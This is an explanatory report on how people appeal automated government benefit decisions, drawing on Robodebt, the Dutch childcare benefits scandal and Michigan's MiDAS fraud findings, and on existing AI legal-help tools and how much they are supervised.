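# AI assistants that help people appeal automated government decisions

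## Automated government decisions and how people appeal them

Governments use software to calculate benefits, compare records across departments, and select claims for fraud checks. The agency (the public body that made the decision) then sends the person an ordinary official letter stopping a payment, reducing an award, or demanding money back. The claimant, meaning the person who receives or applies for the benefit, can usually challenge the decision, first with the agency and then before an independent body, but most claimants never do. An appeals assistant is an AI system that helps a person challenge a government decision and acts in that person's interest. What it can achieve depends on how these decisions are made and what the appeal system allows.

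### Three kinds of automation

An automated decision is one that software makes, or effectively makes, even if an official formally approves it. The simplest form is a rule-based calculation, in which programmers turn the benefit rules into code and the program applies them to the facts on file. Suppose a monthly benefit falls by 50 pence for every pound of earnings. A claimant who earns £400 a month should lose £200. If the employer reports two months' wages in the same month, the program deducts £400, even though its arithmetic is correct. Such errors come from the inputs or from how the programmers read the law, and a misreading affects everyone in the same position.

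Data matching compares records from two sources and treats a difference as a sign of error or fraud. An agency might compare the income a claimant declared with the income in tax office records. The figures can differ for innocent reasons, because the records cover different periods or an employer trades under another name. Australia's Robodebt scheme turned differences like these into debts. Such a debt is usually called an overpayment, meaning money the agency wants back because it says the claimant was not entitled to it.

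A risk score is a number that a model gives a case, and it determines whether the agency investigates. If past investigations found more errors in claims with a recent change of address, the model might rank new claims with that feature higher. The score measures how closely a claim resembles earlier cases, so it proves nothing about this claimant. The claimant may never learn that the score exists, and the letter they eventually receive will be about missing documents or a suspended payment. Real systems often combine a match that finds a difference, a score that ranks it, and a calculation that sets the debt.

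Having an official sign an automated decision often helps less than one would hope, because the official typically sees the result but not the working, and checking a case takes far longer than approving it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes two further problems: many AI systems are opaque even to technically trained administrators, and an agency that replaces its experts with software gradually loses the people who could overrule it. This argument is theoretical, since the accompanying experiment tested how the British public reacts to descriptions of AI in government and did not observe officials at work. Still, the reasoning is plausible enough that a claimant should not take a signature as evidence that somebody examined the case.

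### The stages of a challenge

The United Kingdom has a well-documented appeal route. Most of the evidence about it comes from Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for the extra costs of long-term disability. A health professional recommends a PIP score and a case manager decides, so PIP decisions are not automated in the sense above. But people use the same route to appeal decisions about Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, where software calculates the monthly award.

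A challenge begins with the notice, the letter that gives the decision and the reasons for it. According to Disability Rights UK's *Appeals and mandatory reconsiderations*, a guide for claimants, the claimant normally has one calendar month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a mandatory reconsideration, the British form of internal review, in which the agency looks at its own decision again. The DWP can accept a request up to 12 months late if special circumstances explain the delay. Once the DWP has sent the outcome, the claimant has another month to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that hears appeals against agencies. The DWP must then explain its decision in writing within 28 days, though it can ask for longer.

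The First-tier Tribunal may hold a hearing in person, by telephone or by video, or decide the appeal from the documents alone. A judge hears the case, sometimes with one or two other members, and in disability cases one of those members is a doctor. A claimant who loses can ask for a full statement of reasons, and can appeal to the Upper Tribunal only if the First-tier Tribunal made a legal error.

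Reconsideration was not always compulsory. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, recounts that claimants used to be able to appeal immediately. The DWP looked at the decision again when it received the appeal, and if it did not change the decision, the case went to the tribunal without further action by the claimant. Since 2013, claimants have had to request reconsideration first and then appeal separately. JUSTICE wants to restore direct appeal because people with good cases drop out between the two steps. Garden Court North Chambers' *Late Mandatory Reconsideration Scheme ruled unlawful* (2017) reports a test case in which the Upper Tribunal struck down government restrictions on access to appeals. Claimants can now appeal against the original decision even if the DWP refuses their late request for reconsideration.

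British disability benefits may change again. In November 2026 a government-commissioned review called for a reformed benefit to replace PIP, and the Department for Work and Pensions has promised legislation next year (*Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system*, 2026). An assistant built around today's British procedure would then need revision.

Australia follows a similar order. An Authorised Review Officer inside the agency reviews the decision first. National Legal Aid (2025) has asked for a statutory time limit on this review and suggested 90 days. The case can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in October 2024 (Lawyers Weekly, *Administrative Review Tribunal one year on*).

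The nearest equivalent in the United States is the fair hearing. States run much of the benefits system, including Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes), and federal law requires them to offer a hearing before an official who took no part in the original decision. That official may work for the same agency, so a fair hearing falls somewhere between a British reconsideration and a British tribunal. American law protects claimants earlier. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, whereas a British claimant usually appeals after the money has stopped.

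### Who must prove what, and what the tribunal may decide

The burden of proof determines which side must prove a disputed fact. Generally, a person making a new claim must show that they meet the conditions, and an agency that wants to cut an award or recover an overpayment must show its grounds. The fact must normally be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. British benefit tribunals also ask their own questions, so the burden tends to decide a case only when the evidence leaves the fact unresolved.

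Automation can shift the burden of proof onto the claimant in practice, even when the law stays the same. For example, an agency may send a debt notice based on a data match and ask anyone who disagrees to produce payslips from several years ago. The claimant then has to disprove a figure that the agency never established, and many will pay instead.

It matters just as much whether the reviewing body judges the decision afresh or checks only its legality. Australians call a fresh judgment merits review, and the Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Corporate Plan 2025-26* (2025) lists it as the tribunal's first key activity. The tribunal takes the place of the original decision-maker, considers all the evidence, including new evidence, and reaches its own conclusion. The British First-tier Tribunal works in the same way, but it considers the claimant's circumstances as they were on the date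 of the decision.

A legality check is narrower. The court or higher tribunal asks whether the decision-maker applied the right test, took account of the relevant evidence and followed a fair procedure. If a claimant says she burns herself when she cooks, the First-tier Tribunal can believe her and award the points. The Upper Tribunal can step in if the First-tier Tribunal ignored her evidence or misread the rule on preparing food, but not merely because it would have believed her. Judicial review, in which a court examines the lawfulness of official action, has the same limits. In *Mapping Current Issues in Administrative Justice*, Thomas and Tomlinson place it alongside internal review, tribunals and ombudsman complaints in a British system they call complex and fragmented.

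### How many people challenge, and how many succeed

The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that the reviewing body changes in the claimant's favour. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) has the fullest current figures. It tracks decisions in England and Wales from January 2021 to December 2025 through reconsideration and appeal, and separates initial decisions from reviews of existing awards.

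| Stage | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that the DWP conceded before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Heard cases that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
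| Share of all decisions that went to appeal | 7% | 4% |
| Share of all decisions that a tribunal overturned | 3% | 1% |

More recent tribunal figures are similar. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that claimants won 60% of the social security and child support cases that reached a hearing in April to June 2026. The rate was 67% for PIP and 45% for Universal Credit. The tribunal received 46,000 new appeals in those three months, and the average case was 37 weeks old when it closed. These statistics do not separate decisions made by software from other decisions, so they cannot show how appeals against automated decisions fare.

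In Australia, the Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload 2026-27* (2026) reports a 24% rate of changed decisions for Centrelink, the agency that pays most Australian benefits, and a median time of ten weeks. That rate is lower than the British 60%, but the British figure leaves out every case that ended without a hearing. Wins at a hearing made up about 39% of all the cases the British tribunal closed in the quarter.

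Campaigners tend to quote the 65% figure, while governments tend to quote 3%. When a peer asked in November 2026 what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn, the minister answered 3% (UK Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment*, 2026). Both figures are correct, but neither measures how often decisions are wrong. Anyone who uses 3% as the error rate assumes that every decision nobody appealed was right, and its denominator includes people who received the full award and had nothing to challenge. The 3% also leaves out awards that changed at reconsideration and appeals that the DWP conceded. Adding these brings the total to roughly 7% of initial decisions.

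The 65% has the opposite fault, because the people who reach a hearing are not a random sample of those refused. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and half of the wrongly refused people appeal (50), along with 3% of the rightly refused (27). A tribunal that never makes a mistake will overturn 50 of 77 decisions, or 65%, although the true error rate is 10%. Now suppose 400 of the 1,000 are wrong, but the wrongly refused are so exhausted that only a tenth of them appeal (40), along with 22 of the rightly refused. The same tribunal will overturn 40 of 62 decisions, again 65%, although the true error rate is 40%. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, and *a* and *b* are the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal, the overturn rate is *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*). Calculating *e* from the overturn rate therefore requires knowing *a* and *b*.

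A successful appeal does not always mean that the agency made a mistake. As the Ministry of Justice pointed out in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*, claimants may bring new evidence to the hearing, including their own oral testimony. An official who never saw a consultant's letter, for example, may have made a reasonable decision based on the file. To find the true error rate, independent reviewers would have to reassess a random sample of cases, including those of people who never complained.

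### Why so few people challenge

Administrative burden is researchers' term for the effort, paperwork and stress of dealing with an agency. In 2015 the public administration scholars Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided it into learning costs (finding out the rules and what to do), compliance costs (doing what is required) and psychological costs (the strain of doing it).

All of these appear in the Department for Work and Pensions' *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), a study based on interviews with 37 claimants, 17 of whom had asked for a reconsideration. On the learning side, some could not recall anything in the decision letter about a right to challenge. Others wrongly expected a second assessment or assumed the DWP would contact their doctor for evidence. The compliance costs were often mundane. One claimant went into work while sick to print the form, another spent an hour and three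 quarters on hold, and some had no specialist's letter to send because they were still waiting to see the specialist. As for the psychological costs, people with anxiety dreaded the telephone call, and the original application had worn several claimants out. "If you challenge something, it's a fight," said a claimant who had scored zero points and let the decision stand.

The study is small, and the researchers did not find out how the reconsiderations ended. It shows that burden only partly explains whether people challenge a decision. Some people accepted the decision because they thought it was fair, and others because they expected a challenge to fail. But some claimants persisted through every obstacle because they were angry.

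In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) describe how language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, such as Claude or GPT, could lower each of these costs. Models are most directly suited to lowering learning costs, since they can explain a regulation in plain language and compare a person's circumstances with its conditions. For compliance costs, a model can draft the letter and fill in the form, but it needs access to a calendar, files or a browser to track deadlines or collect documents. The three researchers suggest that a system could lower psychological costs by remembering the whole case, so that the claimant need not explain it again to each new contact, and by following up on its progress on the claimant's behalf.

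These pairings are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and the last is the least certain. Some of the DWP's interviewees would have found it easier to write at home than to speak to a stranger. Others, particularly those with cognitive difficulties, found talking easier than typing and managed with help from a patient person on the telephone. No model can shorten the wait for a specialist. The Timms Review (2026), which called for PIP's replacement, recommended an advocacy service for people who struggle to explain how their condition affects them. This suggests that its members saw a need that clearer letters and better forms would not meet.

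### An appeals assistant and an agency chatbot

An agency's own information chatbot can also reduce learning costs by giving claimants the deadline and the name of the form. Information from an agency can be useful, and several of the DWP's interviewees first learned what evidence to send from the department's telephone staff. But the agency decides what its chatbot may discuss, and is unlikely to set it up to tell a claimant that the decision looks wrong or that the agency has not proved the debt. An appeals assistant serves the claimant's interest, so it has to do this. It also has to be candid when the case is weak, as a good human adviser would be, such as a legal aid lawyer, a welfare rights worker or a nonprofit caseworker.

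General-purpose language models fall between the two. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern help with government. A claimant who pastes a decision letter into such a model and asks it to write an appeal is using it as an appeals assistant, whether or not anyone has checked that it gets the local rules and time limits right.

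## Why appeals did not stop Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's false fraud findings

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each ran a benefits system that wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of people or more. People in all three places had a right to appeal, and some who appealed won, but the demands continued for four years in Australia, about two in Michigan and most of a decade in the Netherlands. Appeals failed to stop them for different reasons. Australian officials disregarded rulings against them, the highest Dutch administrative court sided with the agency, and many people in Michigan learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

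### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme to recover overpayments from Australian benefit claimants. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, piloted it in 2015 and launched the full online version in September 2016. The scheme's software compared the income claimants had declared each fortnight with the annual totals employers had reported to the tax office.

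The department had matched these records for years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the overview of a public inquiry's report, describes how staff used to pick out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies. They read each file, contacted the claimant and, if the difference remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the government planned to process 866,857 discrepancies with as little staff time as possible, because the promised savings depended on it. If a claimant did not explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software used income averaging, which divided that total evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

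A simplified, invented case shows what averaging does. A shop worker earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on the full benefit, correctly declaring no earnings. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

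Suppose the benefit rules disregard the first $150 of fortnightly income and deduct half of the rest. The agency should then have paid her ($500 − $150) ÷ 2 = $175 less in each fortnight on benefit, according to the averaged figures. Her calculated debt over 13 fortnights is 13 × $175 = $2,275, although she actually owes nothing. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, so she would receive a demand for $2,502.50.

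Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, and Australian law permitted it in a few defined situations. Few claimants had such steady earnings. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the inquiry and reported on Austaxpolicy that, among claimants with any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income across the financial year. Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case, had worked full-time for half a financial year and then stopped to study. The software spread her wages over both halves.

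The department had good reason to expect this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the debts staff had calculated by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

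### How claimants came to carry the burden of proof

Australian law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the department needed evidence about particular fortnights before it could lawfully claim a debt. An annual total cannot provide that evidence, as a lawyer explained to LSJ. Robodebt instead asked claimants for the evidence. They received an employer's total and had to either produce details that contradicted it or accept the debt.

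Many people who received Robodebt letters could not provide the pay information the department wanted. It asked for records going back as long as five years, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some claimants did not want to reveal to a former employer that they had been on benefits. The officials who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

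The department had the power to request or compel the documents it was asking claimants to find, as Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In one test case, according to Victoria Legal Aid's submissions to the court, the department used that power to get information from the employer only after the claimant had sued.

Cooperating did not protect people either. Some logged on and confirmed a figure that matched their earnings for the year. Nobody warned them that the software would then average the figure and charge them a debt. Others never saw the first letter because it went to an old address or to an online account they had stopped checking when they left the benefit. During the 2015 pilots, about 60% of claimants did not respond. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged earnings against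 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people who suspected a mistake had no easy way to find it.

### What the department did with the tribunal's rulings

Some claimants still appealed as far as the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, since replaced by the Administrative Review Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat as a tribunal member, set aside a debt based on averaging. He held that averaged tax data was not enough to prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He directed the department to recalculate without averaging, using fortnightly salary records it had statutory power to obtain.

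An individual claimant could hardly have hoped for a better result. A department lawyer reviewed the ruling, found no legal error and advised that there were no grounds for appeal. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes.

By accepting each defeat, the department kept the tribunal's reasoning out of public view. According to the Canberra Times, the tribunal's first tier heard social security appeals in private and did not publish its decisions, while an appeal to the second tier would have made the case public. Carney made four more rulings against averaging that year, and other members reached similar conclusions. The inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The inquiry also found that in those 114 cases the tribunal had not considered the legal provisions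 that might make averaging unlawful.

An adviser preparing a case in mid-2017 therefore could not look up the best available argument. The tribunal member hearing the case could not look it up either, because the department did not mention the earlier rulings or that it had left them unchallenged. The inquiry considered this a breach of the government's duty to help the tribunal reach a correct decision. Meanwhile, the department pointed out that tribunal members disagreed with one another and treated this as permission to continue.

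It is harder to establish how much of this was deliberate. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, told the inquiry that she had not read the March 2017 ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). Her explanation is less convincing because a document summarising the averaging cases already existed, and she sent it to the department's chief counsel in April and May 2017, according to the Attorney-General's Department. A year later, the Department of Social Services dropped an appeal against another adverse ruling after being advised internally that an appeal would make the question of legality public.

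There were also very few rulings relative to the size of the scheme. The New Daily reports that the scheme wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people. Tribunal rulings for and against averaging total 545, or about one for every 700 of those people. Nearly four in five went against averaging. An appeals assistant with that record would look excellent, but the scheme would still have continued.

Complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration, did not help either. When he asked for legal advice on averaging in early 2017, officials withheld the 2014 advice, then gave a false explanation of it. In his April report, he repeated the department's assurance that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers cited the report for years. Most of the damage came later. There were 220,439 reviews under the original online program and 928,751 under the two programs that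 followed it (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). The inquiry concluded that the failure was systemic and that giving each person a right to review could not stop it.

### How Robodebt ended

Claimants made progress by going to court. In February 2019 a claimant, Masterton, asked the Federal Court to rule on the legality of her debt, and the department recalculated it within days. The inquiry concluded that officials wanted to avoid a judgment on averaging. They tried to avoid one again when Amato sued in June. But by October the government's barristers had advised that it had no properly arguable defence to her claim, and the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, had found averaging unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income on 19 November 2019. On the same day lawyers filed a class action, a single lawsuit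 on behalf of everyone affected, which the department could not end by correcting one person's debt.

The Conversation reports that the government agreed in November 2020 to repay $751 million in unlawfully collected debts, with $112 million in interest. The lawyers reopened that settlement in 2024, after the inquiry revealed how much officials knew. The Federal Court approved a second settlement, worth a further $475 million, on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after some of them received their first letter.

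The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry quoted above, made 57 recommendations. Several concern how tribunal rulings should have reached the people in charge. The commission wanted the agency to identify cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and it wanted the new tribunal to publish important first-tier decisions on social security. It also called for a clear way to seek review wherever government automates decisions, and for agencies to release their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, some only in principle. It declined to repeal the exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests.

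Personal accountability has been limited. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford*, the agency's March 2026 report, found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither finding concerned the tribunal's rulings. The agency cleared the other four of corrupt conduct and referred nobody to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal case.

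### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australian claimants usually won when they challenged income averaging at a tribunal, but Dutch parents lost their cases at every level, up to and including the highest administrative court.

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The tax administration's benefits office paid it in monthly advances based on parents' own estimates and settled the account after the year ended. Parents had to pay the remaining costs themselves and keep proof that they had.

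From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to give parents' applications a risk score, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who received a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score. The office also targeted groups. In the best-known case, it suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families that used the agency, before anyone had established what each family had done.

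A risk score or a group investigation could only start a check, and the rule officials applied afterwards caused the financial damage. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the office treated her as entitled to nothing for the year and reclaimed every advance. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €11,000 and the parents owe the remaining €1,000, but they can prove they paid only €700. A benefit proportional to the costs they can prove would be €11,000 × (11,700 ÷ 12,000) = €10,725, so they would have to repay €275. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay €11,000. A missing receipt or a fault in the childcare contract could have the same effect, and a family that had used childcare for several years could owe tens of thousands of euros.

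Families might still have coped if they could have repaid in affordable instalments, but officials could refuse such a plan once they had labelled the debt "intent or gross negligence". The label also kept people out of ordinary debt settlement schemes. Officials could apply it without a court finding of fraud, and often did so without examining what the parent had intended.

Parents could object to the benefits office, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. The Division agreed with the office that a parent who could not prove full payment was entitled to nothing. It also agreed that the statute, which made parents liable for the whole amount to be recovered, left no room to ask whether full recovery was disproportionate to the fault. District judges generally followed that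 reading. A parent who argued in 2015 that it was absurd to repay €11,000 over a €300 gap in her receipts would therefore almost certainly have lost, even though her argument was good.

On 23 October 2019 the Division reversed its position, ruling that the office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid and that officials had to weigh the consequences before demanding full repayment. Parliament had not changed the relevant provision in the meantime. This is strong evidence that the harsh reading had been a choice, even though the judges had sincerely believed the legislature wanted it. In its review, *Lessons from the Childcare Benefit Cases* (2021), the court conceded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

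*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary committee of inquiry, found that parliament, the government and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), the report of a second and broader inquiry, examined several decades of Dutch fraud policy and again found fault with all three branches of the state. It warned that a similar scandal could still happen.

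The change in case law could help a parent whose appeal was still open in October 2019. The decision was already final for people who had lost earlier, or who had never appealed because an adviser correctly told them they would lose. The government had to set up a separate compensation scheme for them, beginning with a €30,000 payment to each parent it recognised as a victim.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

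In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced an ageing computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Like Robodebt, MiDAS matched claimants' records with employers' records. It produced a formal finding that the claimant had committed fraud, whereas Robodebt produced a debt with a small penalty.

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, describes the process. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, so it took the claimants' account as true. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, including a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not reply within ten days, the software entered a finding of fraud, and no official had to review the case.

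Some of the discrepancies came from another form of averaging, which the court called income spreading. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim unemployment benefit for the remaining eight. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings during every week of her claim.

Michigan law punished fraud heavily because fraud requires intent. The state could demand the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a disputed $2,000 could become $10,000 before interest. It could collect the money by taking part of a person's wages or seizing their tax refund. Yet the software treated a failure to answer a message as evidence of intent, even though people have many other reasons for not answering.

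The most common reason people in Michigan did not appeal was that they had not seen the fraud finding. The agency sent many questionnaires and notices to the online accounts people had once used to claim benefits. Someone who had found a job a year or two earlier had no reason to log in. Paper letters often went to old addresses. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which they needed a good reason for being late. Many people first noticed a problem when their pay cheque was smaller or their tax refund did not arrive, and by then the finding was final.

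American law strongly protects the right to a hearing in welfare cases, but that right was of little use to people who did not know there was anything to contest. Those who did appeal had a reasonable chance of winning, because the agency had to prove fraud and often had no evidence beyond the discrepancy and the person's failure to respond. However, each win corrected only one record, and MiDAS continued to issue findings against other people.

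A federal lawsuit ended the practice. Claimants, supported by the United Auto Workers union, sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings later that year. Staff then re-examined 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without any human involvement and reversed 93% of them. In the reversed cases the accusation of fraud was unsupported, but some of those claimants may still have owed money, since a person can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

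The agency also reviewed fraud findings in which an employee had played some part, and about 44% of those were wrong, so an employee's involvement evidently did not make a finding reliable. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the difference in error rates does not measure exactly what the employees contributed.

Michigan was slow to refund and compensate claimants. It repaid about $21 million in 2017 and reduced its fraud penalties. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

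### What an appeals assistant would have had to do

A hypothetical example shows where an assistant could have made a difference. Suppose an agency wrongly demands money from 1,000 people. If 40% of them find out in time, a tenth of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed, appeals correct 32 of the 1,000 errors. An assistant that won every appeal would raise the total to 40. If it also made appealing so easy that half of the 400 people who found out in time appealed, the total would be 200. It would still not help the 600 people who did not find out in time, and the agency would make just as many errors the next month unless it changed its practice.

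Better drafting is therefore a small part of the job, and in Robodebt it would have been useless without a better calculation. An assistant that only checked the arithmetic in the shop worker's case would have confirmed that 13 × $175 is $2,275. To find the error, it would have had to go back to the original records and set out what she earned, what she declared and what the agency paid her each fortnight. Where the payslips no longer existed, it should have asked the agency to use its own powers to obtain the records, as Carney directed. It should also have argued that an annual total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and that a claimant's being unable to reconstruct her earnings from five years ago doesn't prove that she owes the money.

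The Dutch cases call for an assistant that helps people preserve arguments that courts currently reject. This is harder to build because it conflicts with accurate reporting of the law, which designers rightly want. An assistant that reported the law accurately in 2015 would have told parents that proportionality arguments fail. Many would have dropped their appeals, and the court would have had fewer occasions to reconsider. The assistant should still have given that warning, since parents need to know their real chances before they commit money or hope to a case. But it should also have offered to state the argument briefly in the appeal, marked as one that current case law rejects, after any ground that could succeed immediately, such as further proof of payment. An appeal that includes the argument can benefit if it is still open when the law changes.

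Most rejected arguments were rightly rejected, and a court that receives thousands of hopeless ones will have less time for everybody. A sensible assistant would therefore preserve a rejected argument only when it can point to something specific in its favour, such as a dissenting judge, a contrary lower-court ruling, academic criticism, or a penalty far larger than the fault. It would then leave the decision to the claimant, who bears the risk.

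Better legal reasoning would not have helped the people in Michigan who did not know they had been accused. An assistant that starts only when someone uploads a decision letter would not have reached them. They might have found one through a union, food bank, tax preparer or legal aid office, but it would have had to open with a broader question than "What does your letter say?" A person who mentions an unexplained deduction from her wages or a missing tax refund may be describing the result of a decision she has never read. The assistant should help her check old online accounts, ask the agency for every decision on her file, and find out whether she can still appeal late. Former benefit claimants pursued under Robodebt needed the same help, because they had abandoned their accounts and their addresses were out of date.

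Finally, somebody has to pass on what one claimant learns to the next. Carney's reasoning remained in an unpublished decision while hundreds of other people argued the same point from the beginning, against a department that had read the earlier result and knew it had no answer. If the claimants had agreed to share their anonymized outcomes, an assistant could have given each new appellant the successful argument and told them that the department had declined to challenge it. Pooled results can also reveal a faulty system, but this requires different methods and human lawyers willing to act on the findings. The Australian and Michigan schemes ended only after claimants and their lawyers challenged the underlying practice in court.

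## Choosing who runs the assistant and what it may do without a human adviser

Whoever runs an appeals assistant must pay for it, keep its rules up to date, answer for its mistakes, and decide which steps it can take alone and which need an adviser. If advisers must check every sentence, the assistant can serve only as many people as they have time for, but without any checks a claimant can lose a good appeal through an error she had no way of noticing.

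### Existing tools, from least to most autonomous

The simplest kind of tool doesn't need a language model. Advicenow, a legal information service run by a British charity, offers online forms for challenging benefit decisions. Its form for a tribunal submission starts a sentence in each box for the claimant to finish. She can look at other people's answers if she gets stuck, and the form turns hers into a document she can upload or post. Staff can read everything the form might add before anyone uses it, so it won't cite an invented case. But it can't read a decision letter or check a calculation. A Robodebt claimant could have completed such a form correctly without discovering that the department had averaged her income.

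According to Advicenow's *PIP Mandatory Reconsideration Request Letter Tool*, research found that using the form more than doubles a claimant's chance of a changed decision at reconsideration. However, people who find and finish the form may have stronger cases than people who don't, which could explain some of the difference. Advicenow's *PIP Mandatory Reconsideration Request Tool new version* reports that an earlier version had 70,158 visitors and 7,845 downloaded letters, about one letter for every nine visitors.

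Frontline Q answers typed questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit. The nonprofit Frontline Justice built it with Josef, a legal software company, tried it in Alaska and is now extending it to Arizona and Texas. LawNext's *Frontline Justice and Josef Partner on Multi-State Rollout of AI* (2026) explains that clients never use it. Its users are community justice workers, who are librarians, health workers and other local staff trained to give limited legal help. They used to email a supervisor with a client's question and sometimes wait days for an answer.

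Legal aid lawyers oversee the answers, according to Josef, and each state has its own version. Workers can also add information. One found a telephone number that reliably reached a helpful person at the benefits office, and once it was validated, every justice worker in Alaska could look it up. This makes good use of scarce lawyers, because many workers can rely on guidance that a lawyer has checked once. There is less evidence of results. Alaska's justice workers helped families obtain $23 million in SNAP benefits, but LawNext credits this to the programme before it had any AI.

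Nava, a company that builds technology for government programmes, gave caseworkers in Los Angeles a chatbot that covers many benefits. Its language model looks up documents and answers from them rather than from memory, a method called retrieval. The caseworker sees the answer with links to its sources and decides what to tell the client. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, or one a week, and use fell over time. Nava found that some caseworkers forgot the chatbot existed or felt they already knew the answer. Others feared passing on outdated rules and wanted a date on every answer.

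A caseworker who knows the client can notice when an answer doesn't fit the client's circumstances, but she may not notice when it misstates the law. Citizens Advice, a British network of advice charities, has tried a stricter arrangement. *Introducing Caddy* explains that the charity's assistant, Caddy, sends every answer to a supervisor before the adviser sees it. According to Stanford Law School, the supervisors became a bottleneck, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves.

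Garfield AI, a law firm in England, does more of the work on a case than the other assistants. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and doesn't handle benefits cases. Its software has prepared a case from the first demand letter up to the trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes the firm's first trial win, in which a freelancer recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield drafted her claim, answered the other side's counterclaim, wrote four witness statements and assembled the trial documents. A human barrister then argued the case at a three-hour hearing.

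The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in 2025 under conditions that a benefits assistant could also adopt. The software can't propose case law, where hallucinations (false model output presented as fact) are a particular danger. It takes a step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. At launch the founder checked every output himself, which Law Gazette noted would not be viable if the business grew.

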